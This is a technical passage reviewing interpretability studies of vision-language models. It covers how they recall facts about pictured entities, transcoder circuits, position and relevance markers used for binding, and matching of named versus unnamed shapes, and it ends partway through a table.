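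The researchers compared each of 14 VLMs with the language model it was built from, or with itself if it was trained on images and text together. They asked questions about pictures from Wikipedia. Each VLM first had to name the pictured entity, and the researchers discarded the question if it could not, which left 1,000 questions per model. The comparison model received the name instead of the picture. The table shows accuracy in per cent for nine models, for direct answers and for answers after a few sentences of written reasoning.

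| VLM | Name, direct | Picture, direct | Name, after reasoning | Picture, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
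| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures when answering directly. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and two Gemma-3 models. Some of the eleven lost only 2–4 points, which could be partly noise, but the LLaVA models lost more than a third of their accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL has the same adapter design as LLaVA, so the design alone doesn't cause the problem. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from Qwen2.5-VL's training on more than four trillion multimodal tokens.

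Some of LLaVA's loss may come from fine-tuning rather than from pictures, because fine-tuning the language model could have damaged its factual knowledge or its ability to follow the required answer format. Testing the fine-tuned model with names in text would measure this damage. Nikankin and colleagues compared each model with itself, but they didn't exclude pictures that it failed to recognise. On their questions, Gemma-3-12B did 14 points worse with photographs than with names, but it showed no gap when Venhoff and colleagues excluded recognition failures. Gemma's difficulty may therefore lie mostly in recognition, although the two studies asked different questions.

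To see where recall happens, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the name or the image tokens and used gradients to estimate which layers' outputs mattered for restoring the prediction. Every text model used two sites: early layers at the name's tokens, and middle to late layers at the final token. When answering from a picture, the three LLaVA models they examined used only the second site, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both.

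Next, they tried to supply what LLaVA was missing. For each model, they took 100 questions that the original language model had answered correctly and the VLM incorrectly. They recorded the outputs of the early feed-forward networks at the name's tokens and inserted them into the VLM's run on the picture. The picture has no tokens for the name, so they used gradients to choose the position where the insertion should move the VLM most towards the language model's answer. This corrected 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% for a random position and 13% for back-patching.

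This is close to the swap between text and picture that would test for a shared format. A VLM processing a photograph can use vectors from a text about the same thing. Copying the inserted name can't explain this, because the name doesn't contain the answer. However, the text model retrieves facts in its early feed-forward networks, so their outputs may already encode "Argentina", and the later layers would then only need to pass it on. The result shows that content missing from the early layers causes some of the errors, but not that the content is missing because the VLM recognizes the subject late.

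Venhoff and colleagues trained probes to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well at every layer. But the researchers applied the probes to the average of the question tokens, so the results show when information about the object reaches the question. LLaVA's image tokens might contain that information in earlier layers.

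This distinction could explain why back-patching helps so little with recall. Back-patching moves only image tokens, which may not contain the glacier's identity if LLaVA first identifies it at the question tokens. Nikankin and colleagues also suspect that better processing at the query positions is necessary. In Gemma, the entity already seems to be available early, so back-patching should help little if the two-hop account is right. The comparison by Venhoff and colleagues was also a weak test of back-patching, because they used only one fixed range of layers per model. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they inserted the copied tokens at layers 13–23, so those tokens never passed through the earliest layers. According to Venhoff and colleagues, an earlier study of LLaVA-1.5-7B proposed a different cause, that too few layers remain for recall once the model has processed the picture.

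Written reasoning can get around the problem because when the model writes "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name becomes text and passes through every layer from the first. Reasoning removed the gap for Pixtral-12B and roughly halved it for LLaVA-1.5-13B. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point, and its reasoning often led to less structured responses. Reasoning also helped Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which seemed to recall facts about pictures through the normal early layers and so to avoid the two-hop problem. It raised Gemma's accuracy by 6 points with pictures and 1 with names, and Qwen's by 15 and 5. The prompt for pictures also asked the models to describe the picture and identify its subject, which may have improved recognition.

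For newer models that reason before answering, the main difficulty appears to be recognition. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B on 1,257 questions about pictured entities. Recognition failures accounted for 76.3% of the wrong answers, and the models answered most questions correctly once they named the entity. Inserting a clue to the entity's identity into a faulty chain of reasoning helped recognition, but a general description of the picture did not. The models' own words can therefore help them access stored facts, but only if those words identify the right entity.

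### Tracing features with transcoders

The circuits so far consist of heads, neurons and layers, which have no obvious meaning on their own. A transcoder breaks the work of a feed-forward network into features that people can try to interpret. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the vector it receives, it predicts what the network will do to that vector:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

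Here $x$ is the input to the feed-forward network and $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ its output. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the others to zero. Unlike an autoencoder, which shows which features a vector contains, a transcoder shows which features a layer detects and what it outputs in response.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained one transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B, with $k = 48$. For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature $s$ contributes to a later feature or output word $t$:

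$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection from $s$ to $t$. If a "planet" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Mars" feature, it contributes 1 to that feature's input. To make these contributions add up exactly, the method keeps attention weights and other nonlinear steps fixed at their values for the prompt, so the graph doesn't explain why one token attends to another. Separate error nodes account for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. People then inspect the inputs that activate each feature most, label the feature, and group similar features into a readable circuit.

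Yang and colleagues report that features combining visual and semantic content appear only from around layer 20. Earlier features mostly respond to one modality, and the earliest respond to small visual details such as textures and digits. In the circuit for a photograph of Mars, a general visual feature for planets leads to more specific ones and then to a feature that responds to both the planet's appearance and the word "Mars". When the researchers suppressed the visual Mars features in the middle layers and activated those for Earth, later features and the output changed to Earth. This shows that the visual features affect the answer, at least in this example.

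Other cases suggest that visual resemblance persists in the language model. A photograph of a sea otter strongly activated a feature for sea lions, and planet features activated features for rockets and space shuttles that weren't in the picture. Yang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a separate visual space. But the sea otter photograph also activated a feature for pictures of animals with "sea" in their names, including sea urchins and sea slugs, which look nothing like otters. That feature is hard to call purely visual because it groups pictures by a shared word.

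Such features can lead to an error when a picture shows a hand with six fingers. The researchers found a direct path from a visual feature for hands to the number five, but no feature for six. The model scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits. It had apparently associated the sight of a hand with "five" without counting the fingers. The vision encoder could be the cause, if it doesn't convey the sixth finger clearly enough.

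The evidence on arithmetic is less consistent. When the model is given a picture of a simple sum, visual features for the resulting numeral are active in the middle layers, so the main paper suggests that the model calculates partly in a visual space. Its appendix suggests that semantic features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers perform the calculation. It adds that visual and semantic content may meet earlier for simple things such as numerals. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result.

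*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) applied transcoders to captions written by the same model. Nouns and adjectives depended on a few patches, usually on or near the thing they described. In the examples shown, removing the transcoders' ten top-ranked patches lowered a word's probability more than removing the autoencoders' top ten. As a control, the researchers paired photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?". The transcoders found little connection between the image and the answer, and removing the top patches had almost no effect. Removing any other patches should also have little effect, since the answer doesn't depend on the picture, so only the weak connection is evidence about the transcoders. The shape of these circuits was also modestly predictive of errors. A classifier using five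 measures, such as how far apart the connected tokens are, separated hallucinated from correct answers with a score of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, on 150 examples.

Labels such as "Mars" probably make the features sound more specific than they are. Damianos and colleagues counted how many different words activated each of the 40,960 features in a layer. Only four features responded to a single word, and about half responded to 21–100 words. This makes a label based on a few top examples less reliable, but it doesn't prove that features mix unrelated concepts, since a feature for dogs would legitimately respond to "dog", "puppy" and "terrier".

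That weakness affects the claim that the modalities meet around layer 20. Researchers may call a feature visual because its strongest examples are pictures, even though it also responds, more weakly, to text. Transcoders may also learn separate features for the sight of Mars and the word "Mars" only because a constant offset separates image tokens from text tokens. Wybitul and colleagues removed that offset and found matching directions for pictures and words at layer 1 of the same model. Comparing the output vectors (columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$) of paired visual and textual features would help reconcile the two results. If the early features for the sight and the name of Mars write nearly the same vector, the layer already translates both into a common format, even though it uses different features to detect them.

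## Abstract markers for position and relevance

A model that has picked out "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" still has to work out which colour goes with which shape. Suppose it simply added up the vectors for the four features:

$$v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{circle}}$$

Adding the vectors for "red," "square," "blue" and "circle" gives the same sum whether the square or the circle is red. Researchers call the task of keeping "red" with "square" the binding problem. Image tokens solve part of it, because patches on the square and patches on the circle have separate vectors. But an object usually covers several patches, and to answer "What is left of the circle?" the model must find one object by its shape and then report the shape of another. A symbolic index would help because it marks an object without describing it.

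### Binding IDs in text models

The idea comes from research on text-only models. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a language model attaches the same abstract marker, a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute. In the sentence "The square is red and the circle is blue", the vectors at the four words would be roughly

$$\begin{aligned} h_{\text{square}} &= f(\text{square}) + b_1, & h_{\text{red}} &= f(\text{red}) + b'_1 \\ h_{\text{circle}} &= f(\text{circle}) + b_2, & h_{\text{blue}} &= f(\text{blue}) + b'_2 \end{aligned}$$

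Here $f$ encodes the word's content, and $b_k$ and $b'_k$ encode ID $k$ for entities and attributes respectively. To find the square's colour, the model retrieves the attribute with ID 1. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions of two attributes' vectors in the context, the model still matched each attribute with its original entity, so it was not relying on the attributes' positions.

Later work found that models don't rely on a single kind of index. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine language models with 2–72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Markers for an entity's place in the order were reliable at the beginning and end of the context but imprecise in the middle. The models also matched the words themselves and used pointer-like references to the target.

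### First a position, then the object's features

Assouel and colleagues looked for a similar mechanism in pictures. They gave VLMs a picture and an unfinished description, such as "This image contains a red square and a", which the model should complete with "blue circle". Assouel and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads do this in turn:

1. ID retrieval heads work at the words "red square" and fetch that object's position from the image tokens.
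2. ID selection heads work at the final token and compute the position of the object that the description has not mentioned yet.
3. Feature retrieval heads use this position to fetch the colour and shape from the image tokens there.

To find the selection heads, the researchers used a second picture with the square and the circle swapped. The correct answer is "blue circle" for both pictures, so copying the output of a head that carries the answer's features from one run to the other should change nothing. A head that carries the answer's position would output "right" for the first picture and "left" for the second. Copying its output at the final token from the second run into the first should make the model describe the object on the left and repeat "red". Copying outputs in the same way at the words "red square" identifies the ID retrieval heads. For the feature retrieval heads, the second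 picture keeps all positions and changes only the features of the unmentioned object.

The mediation score measures how far copying moves the model from its original answer $a$ towards the predicted answer $a^*$:

$$s = \big(M(c^*)[a^*] - M(c^*)[a]\big) - \big(M(c)[a^*] - M(c)[a]\big)$$

$M(c)[a]$ is the model's score for $a$ in the original run, and $c^*$ is the run with the copied output. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the highest-scoring ID retrieval heads were mainly in layers 12–16, the selection heads in layers 18–19 and the feature retrieval heads in layers 20–27. The same sequence appeared in six other Qwen and LLaVA models.

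They then edited the positions directly in realistic generated scenes with two animals of different colours. They estimated the markers for "left" and "right" by averaging over many pictures, then subtracted the marker the model had computed and added the other one. This made the model name the other animal's colour in more than 79% of cases for every group of heads and every model. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best combination of strength and number of heads. An average over many pictures contains little information about any particular animal, so the marker must be largely independent of content.

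The feature retrieval heads can find the right patches only if the image tokens carry matching markers. Assouel and colleagues tested this in the first version of their paper by swapping the position component between the keys of two objects. When they did this in layers 21–28, where the feature retrieval heads are, and asked Qwen2-VL-7B for the colour of one shape, it gave the colour of the other in 93–99% of cases. The swap had far less effect in earlier layers.

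The markers also transfer between tasks. The researchers estimated them from the description task and added them while the model answered questions about, for example, the color of the object directly above another object. Accuracy rose in all five models that had room to improve. Because the added marker already identified the correct object, this result shows that later heads can use the same marker in both tasks, but not that the model computes the marker itself in the second task.

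VLMs often make binding errors when objects share colours or shapes, and position markers are weaker in such pictures. With nine objects, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy was 99% when the objects were distinct and 89% when they shared features. With sixteen, it was 79% and 59%. For pictures with shared features, Assouel and colleagues replaced the final token's vector at layer 18 with the average from pictures of distinct objects that had the same target position. This raised accuracy to 94% with nine objects and 70% with sixteen, about halfway to the level for distinct objects. Since the replacement supplied the correct position, the remaining errors may arise when the model retrieves the features.

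### Position spread over the background

These experiments show that models use position information, but not which part of the model supplies it. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) traced this information in five VLMs. The simplest images show three coloured squares in a row, and the model must name the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one.

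Linear probes trained on the squares' image tokens, taken directly after the connector, distinguished the left, middle and right squares almost perfectly on new pictures. The probes also classified background patches consistently, in vertical strips. For example, they classified a patch above or below the left square as "left".

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers took a second picture in which the outer squares had exchanged colours, so that, for example, red was on the right instead of the left. They then replaced the tokens of each outer square in the first picture with those of the same-coloured square in the second. Each position kept its colour, but the red square's tokens on the left now carried the order information of a square on the right. Replacing only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer, but replacing the whole strips, including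 the background, made Qwen2-VL-7B answer "blue" instead of "red" at every depth from the connector's output to layer 24.

Each strip was four tokens wide on a 12 × 12 grid, so the two strips contained 96 of the 144 image tokens, while the two squares contained only eight. When the researchers swapped only the squares, most tokens still carried the old order and may have outweighed the squares' markers. Swapping the background and leaving the squares in place would show how much each contributes.

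The result is also hard to reconcile with the key exchange, where changing the objects' own patches was enough. The difference may arise because Assouel and colleagues changed the keys in every layer from 21 onwards, whereas Cui and colleagues replaced the vectors at a single layer, so attention could have restored the old order from the background. This explanation is weaker for swaps made shortly before the model fetches the colour, because few layers remain for restoring the order.

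Cui and colleagues then tried to remove all order information from the connector's output. They replaced each object's tokens with tokens from an image of the same object alone in the center, and the background tokens with those from an empty image. The table gives accuracy before and after the removal. Chance accuracy is 33%.

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 → 60 | 100 → 62 | 100 → 43 |
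| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100 → 62 | 100 → 51 | 96 → 19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 → 57 | 99 → 64 | 99 → 54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 55 → 41 | 55 → 78 | 63 → 42 |

The large drops in the first three models suggest that most of the order information comes from the vision encoder. Some of the loss could instead arise because the replaced tokens all wrongly indicate the middle, a combination that never occurred in the model's training. But accuracy mostly stayed above chance, and swapping only the squares' tokens now changed Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, in layers 11–20. The language model had apparently rebuilt the order in the objects' own tokens. Pixtral seems to depend on this second mechanism even with normal input, which could explain its low accuracy.

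In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping strips in the connector's output had no effect, but the same swap worked from layer 1 onwards. Cui and colleagues attribute this to DeepStack's extra input to the early layers.

They also report that strengthening the order signal corrects errors on ordinary photographs. Adding the probes' directions to all image tokens corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's failures and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. These figures are upper bounds because they chose the best strength separately for each question. When they fixed the strength in advance and tested it on other failures, the probe directions corrected 33 of 114 and random directions corrected 16.

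A stronger order signal may not have produced these gains. The method, as the paper describes it, adds the same vectors to every image token, which leaves the differences between left and right tokens unchanged. A probe for horizontal position also corrected vertical errors almost as often as a vertical probe did (33% versus 35%). Cui and colleagues see this as evidence of a shared code for order, but it could also reflect a more general effect on how the model processes the image.

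### Position on the words for objects

Other experiments found position markers in the text of the question. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, ran VLMs on a photograph and its mirror image and swapped activations between the runs. Swapping the image tokens in early layers reversed the model's answer, as did swapping all text tokens in later layers. Swapping just the object names had an effect only in a narrow band of middle layers.

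To isolate the marker on these words, the researchers placed $N$ objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid and asked about them. With $\phi(o,i,j)$ as the vector at the word for object $o$ when the object is in cell $(i,j)$, the marker is

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\Big[\phi(o,i,j) - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i',j'}\phi(o,i',j')\Big]$$

The subtraction removes what stays the same wherever the object is, such as the meaning of "bottle". Averaging over objects removes most of what is specific to any one object. In tests on real photographs, Kang and colleagues then added the marker for one side to the object word and subtracted the marker for the opposite side. Across 11 models, this reversed the preference between "left" and "right" in a median of 64.6% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The high rate for random vectors suggests that the intervention also disrupts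 the model in ways unrelated to position.

A simple derivation explains how such markers could arise. Suppose the vector of a patch is the sum of its content and a code $\psi(i,j)$ for its position. If the word "circle" attends to the circle's patch, it copies a transformed version of both. Averaging out the content leaves

$$\Delta(i,j) \approx M\big(\psi(i,j) - \bar\psi\big)$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix for each model and $\bar\psi$ is the average position code. A linear map of this kind, restricted to three dimensions, explained about 85% or more of the variance in the markers. The model can't depend entirely on a built-in code, though, because Kang and colleagues found similar markers for time in two video models that receive timing information only as text.

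Background strips and object words can hold the same information at different stages of one process. In the running example, the encoder would spread information about left and right across the image tokens. In the middle layers, the word "circle" would receive "right", and the final token would then compute the neighbouring position and retrieve the shape there. This also fits the text-mediated pathway that Salazar and colleagues found for spatial relations. However, the derivation assumes that a word gets position from the object's own patch, whereas the strip swaps suggest that position could come from much of the surrounding background.

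When LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B answered incorrectly, the markers on object words tended to be wrong too, so the mistake had often happened before the model compared the two positions. LLaVA had particular difficulty with depth. Markers that made "above" more likely also made "front" more likely, as if the model were representing three dimensions with only two.

### Speech, and longer lists of words

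Models that process sound appear to use separate markers for time and place. Jung, Jang and Chung (2026), in *Who Says What*, showed four audio-visual models videos in which four animals each say the name of a country. To complete "Japan is said by the", a model first represents when "Japan" was spoken, then where the speaker is, and then which animal is there. Experiments that copied activations between videos supported all three steps.

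The models were poor at this task, so the researchers listed the other three pairs in the prompt. A model could then name the remaining animal by elimination, without linking the voice to a speaker. But changing when "Japan" was spoken and copying the resulting activations at that word also changed the answer, which wouldn't happen if the models relied on elimination alone. Without the extra pairs, the models failed mainly at the step from time to place, and inserting the correct markers there improved accuracy.

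Learning from pictures can also change how a model binds words in text. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists such as "red circle, green triangle", followed by a letter for each shape. Given a colour, the model had to find the matching shape and then give its letter. It never saw more than eight objects in training, and its accuracy on longer lists averaged 37.2%. The researchers then continued training with pictures in place of the lists, and finally with a mixture of pictures and text. Accuracy on the longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

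One possible cause is that pictures take up many more tokens than short lists, so the model becomes used to longer inputs. To test this, the researchers inserted meaningless tokens into the training lists. This alone raised the text-only model to 57.5%, an increase almost two thirds as large as the gain from pictures. The model trained on pictures reached 83.6% with the same treatment, so longer inputs don't explain the whole effect.

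Activation swaps showed that the text-only model found shapes mainly by their place in the list, but after training on pictures it mainly matched their content. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that an object's place in a picture doesn't reliably correspond to a place in the token sequence, which makes counting along the list useless. The Qwen models show a similar but weaker pattern. On a text task that also required two lookups, Qwen3-VL averaged 63.5% and the text-only Qwen3 48.2%, while the two Qwen2 models scored about the same. These pairs of models differ in more than visual training, so the small transformer is better evidence of the cause.

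### A marker for what the question is about

In most experiments, the image tokens can't reflect the question because the causal mask hides text that follows the image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question before the image in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* and found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B then mark which objects are relevant to it.

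The experiments used three tasks: counting the shapes with a given colour or form, saying whether such a shape is present, and naming the object on a given side of another. Probes on each object's image tokens predicted whether the question was about that object. In Qwen2.5-VL, probe accuracy started near chance (50%) and peaked in the middle to late layers. It stayed at chance in every layer when the image came after an empty prompt, a description of all the objects, or a list of objects that weren't in the image.

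These controls rule out the possibility that the probes relied on colour or shape to predict relevance. They don't by themselves show that the marker is abstract, because the control prompts don't indicate which object the later label will refer to. For counting, a probe could also succeed by detecting that an object matches a word in the prompt. The spatial task is more informative because "What shapes are above the green square?" doesn't mention any feature of the target object.

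Song and colleagues also tested whether the marker affects answers. They took an object's vector when the question was about that object, subtracted its vector when the question was not, and averaged the difference over many pictures. Adding the result to a blue cross's vector could make the model count the cross among the green shapes. This steering succeeded in about 60% of cases for counting and nearly always for the other two tasks, and it consistently outperformed adding random vectors of the same length. Markers from one task usually worked in the others, but those from the spatial task transferred poorly to counting. Markers from the synthetic pictures also worked on photographs.

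The question also changes how colour and shape are represented. Song and colleagues built a vector for "red" by averaging the tokens of all red objects and subtracting the average token of all objects. After the prompt "Focus on the color of each object in the image", tokens pointed more strongly along the vectors for their colours, and a prompt about shape had the same effect for the shape vectors. When a question identified one object by its position, the representation of that object's colour and shape also became stronger, several layers after the relevance marker first appeared.

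The researchers then froze the tokens of the relevant object from a chosen layer onwards. This made the model less confident in the right colour or shape, even when they froze the tokens only in the last layers. But freezing stops all further changes to those tokens, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the stronger features.

*Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* similarly reports that a vision transformer trained to take a question into account develops its own sequence of steps for finding the object the question asks about. But marking relevance may not help a model answer, since accuracy mostly fell when Abhinandan and colleagues put the question first.

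### How symbolic the markers are

Papers use "symbolic" in conflicting senses. Assouel and colleagues call a marker symbolic when it doesn't depend on content, whereas Buzeta and colleagues call binding symbolic when the model matches content instead of position. The result from Buzeta and colleagues therefore doesn't show that a model learns from pictures to use the kind of marker that Assouel and colleagues describe.

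The position markers are abstract in some respects. One averaged vector works for many different objects, and models can use it in more than one task. Assouel and colleagues compare the markers to the visual indexes that Pylyshyn, who argued that mental images are propositional, proposed for human vision. The markers in the Qwen models also reflect more than location on the page, since an object in the same spot received a different marker depending on whether it was, say, the upper left or lower right member of its group.

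Position markers are more like map coordinates than variables in logic. They are continuous and keep the layout of the picture, while logical variables are discrete and arbitrary, so $x$ could just as well be called $y$. The markers that Kang and colleagues extracted form an approximate grid, and shifting an object's marker step by step gradually changed answers about whether the object was near another. The markers also have a built-in order. When asked to list four objects in a 2 × 2 arrangement, Qwen2-VL-7B always went from left to right and top to bottom. The markers depend partly on content, since they become weaker when objects look alike.

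It is also debatable how much of this the models learn, because their architecture already supplies position codes. Assouel and colleagues reply that these codes don't group the patches of one object or create attention heads that retrieve and select positions.

An index lets a model do part of its reasoning before it retrieves an object's appearance. For example, it can work out which position is left of the circle before the final token contains any information about the square there. This step doesn't require translating the square into words, although the image tokens may already represent it in a text-like format. The experiments used objects and colours that have names, so it is unclear whether the same markers work for shapes without names. Researchers could test this by placing one of Shahgir and colleagues' squiggles to the left of the circle and asking what colour the object in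 that position is. If swapping position markers changed the answer as reliably as it does for squares, the model could keep track of an object it has no word for.

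## Giving the same content as a picture, a description or a name

Researchers can also investigate format without looking at a model's vectors, by holding the content fixed and changing only how the model receives it. In the running example, they could ask the same question about the picture and about the sentence "A red square is to the left of a blue circle". A model that takes in both equally well and represents them in the same format should be equally accurate on both. Researchers could also replace the square with a squiggle that has no name. On the strong text-like view, the model should then fail when the answer depends on the squiggle's exact shape.

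Both tests rely on inferring a format from a model's failure. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to format, so the tests' value depends on how well their controls rule those reasons out.

### Matching things with and without names

In their four-way matching task between two pictures, Shahgir and colleagues compared named with unnamed items of three kinds:

- **Object parts.** In photographs of similar objects, some points have common names, such as a bicycle's pedal. Others don't, such as the joint between the handlebars and the stem.
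- **Shapes.** Ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, were compared with computer-generated squiggles.
- **Faces.** Celebrities whom the model could name were compared with AI-generated strangers. The same image generator produced the test pictures of both groups, and all the faces were of East Asian men, so neither image artefacts nor broad differences in appearance could give the answer away.

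The table shows accuracy in per cent when the model answered directly, when it reasoned in writing first, and when the researchers picked the option whose image tokens were most similar to the reference. Guessing would give 25%.

| Items and model | Named: direct | Named: after reasoning | Named: tokens compared | Unnamed: direct | Unnamed: after reasoning | Unnamed: tokens compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
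| Parts, Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Parts, InternVL3.5-14B | 31.9 | 43.4 | 56.4 | 28.4 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Shapes, InternVL3.5-14B | 55.1 | 90.9 | 89.5 | 32.6 | 31.4 | 90.4 |
| Faces, Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Faces, Gemma-3-12B | 50.4 | 48.6 | 51.8 | 36.5 | 34.2 | 42.1 |

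The shapes give the clearest result. InternVL3.5-14B did far worse on squiggles than on common shapes such as stars and circles. Its image tokens distinguished squiggles from one another just as well as they did common shapes, so the gap probably isn't just due to squiggles looking more alike. Written reasoning helped the model only when the shapes had names. In Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning lowered accuracy on squiggles by 19 points. One sample response from the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B described a squiggle as having a "roof-like" top and then attributed the same feature to the wrong option.

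The photographs give weaker evidence about internal format than the shapes do. Shahgir and colleagues emphasise that the gap between comparing tokens and the model's best answer was larger for unnamed parts (13.7 points against 3.3 in Qwen3-VL-8B). However, the best answers came after written reasoning, in which the model can write down a name. When models answered directly, the gap was clearly larger for unnamed parts in only two of eight models and smaller in four. For shapes, the gap with direct answers was larger for unnamed items in seven of eight models.

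The results for faces are also harder to interpret because each model recognised only 8–11 celebrities, and comparing image tokens also distinguished celebrities from one another better than strangers. Recognising a face may sharpen its representation, or the strangers may have looked more alike. Image tokens showed a similar gap in an extra test on art styles. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 72.0% of paintings by painters it could name and 47.8% of the others, while comparing image tokens gave 68.2% and 51.2%. There is therefore little sign that the model failed to use information available in its tokens.

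To check whether models recover names internally, Shahgir and colleagues applied the logit lens. For one patch of a star in Gemma-3-12B, the top word had nothing to do with the picture until about layer 30. It then passed through "triangle" and "pointed" to "star" at layer 34. A patch of a squiggle decoded to "legs". To summarise many pictures, they collected the set $W$ of top words for each item's tokens and measured how little the sets of two items overlap:

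$$D(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|W_A \cap W_B|}{|W_A \cup W_B|}$$

If the words decoded for a star are "star", "pointed" and "red", and those for a circle are "circle", "round" and "red", they share one word out of five, so the distance is 0.8. Named shapes and faces had larger distances than unnamed ones from layer 4 onwards. Names can't explain this difference in the early layers, because the decoded words were still meaningless there. Some of the difference is probably due to how different the items look, which could affect the late layers too.

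Names may also appear too late to affect Gemma 3's direct answer. The lens finds the word at layer 34, but image tokens in the newer Gemma 4 12B stopped affecting multiple-choice answers at around layer 26, and Gemma 3 may be similar.

### Teaching a name or teaching the task

If models fail because they lack a name for a shape, giving them one should help. Shahgir and colleagues fine-tuned two small models to name the squiggles, using ordinary words such as "cup", people's names, or random strings such as "0QK2Z2". Each training exercise used one picture with at most two shapes, so the models never practised comparing pictures. The table gives accuracy on the matching task when the models answered directly.

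| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| People's names | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary words | 86.0 | 50.5 |

Even meaningless names doubled accuracy. The trained Qwen model now matched labels in its written reasoning, labeling both the reference and one of the options a brick. Qwen was most accurate with the kinds of names that made the decoded words most distinct.

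The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the name, though. Training also made the models familiar with the squiggles. One exercise asked which of two shapes, A or B, had a given name, so the models also practiced linking shapes to letters. Comparing image tokens directly worked better after training too, so the tokens had changed. A useful control would repeat the exercises with the names reshuffled each time, so that the model gets the same practice but can't learn a name.

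Training on the matching task itself worked even better. After 1,000 pairs of pictures with squiggles, both models reached 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity. They also improved on mazes, which look nothing like squiggles. At medium complexity, Qwen rose from 28.6% to 90.5% and Gemma from 31.9% to 99.3%. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to compare shapes visually, since they had no names for these new shapes. The training also slightly improved Qwen's free descriptions of what had changed between two scenes, from 4.5 to 5.1 on a 10-point scale, so it taught more than how to answer multiple-choice questions.

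The transfer to photographs fits this account less well. Qwen improved by 15.7 points on named parts but only 5.7 on unnamed ones, whereas a purely visual skill should help at least as much on unnamed parts. Training may also have taught the model to find the marked points, which models often fail to do, according to Fu and colleagues. It could then have used names for the parts it could name.

The failures on squiggles, the harm from describing them and the gains from names all support the strong text-like view of how these models usually solve the task. But that view isn't strictly true, even before extra training. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 57.1% of squiggles when it answered directly, more than twice the rate of guessing, and did worse when it described them first. Training on 1,000 examples was enough for two small models to match shapes they had never seen, so the reliance on names seems to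 come from ordinary training rather than a limit of the architecture.

### Counterfactual pictures with matching sentences

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, compared pictures with sentences. They assembled 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as an animal with the wrong number of legs, and paired each with a sentence stating the same fact. They told six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families either to consider only the evidence or to ignore it. An example counted as correct only if the model obeyed both instructions:

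$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{prefers the shown answer when told to consider}\big]\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[\text{prefers the usual answer when told to ignore}\big]$$

"Prefers" means the model gives one answer a higher probability than the other. The table shows the average scores of the six models before any fine-tuning by the researchers.

| Attribute | Picture | Sentence |
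|---|---|---|
| Number of parts or objects | 2.8 | 60.4 |
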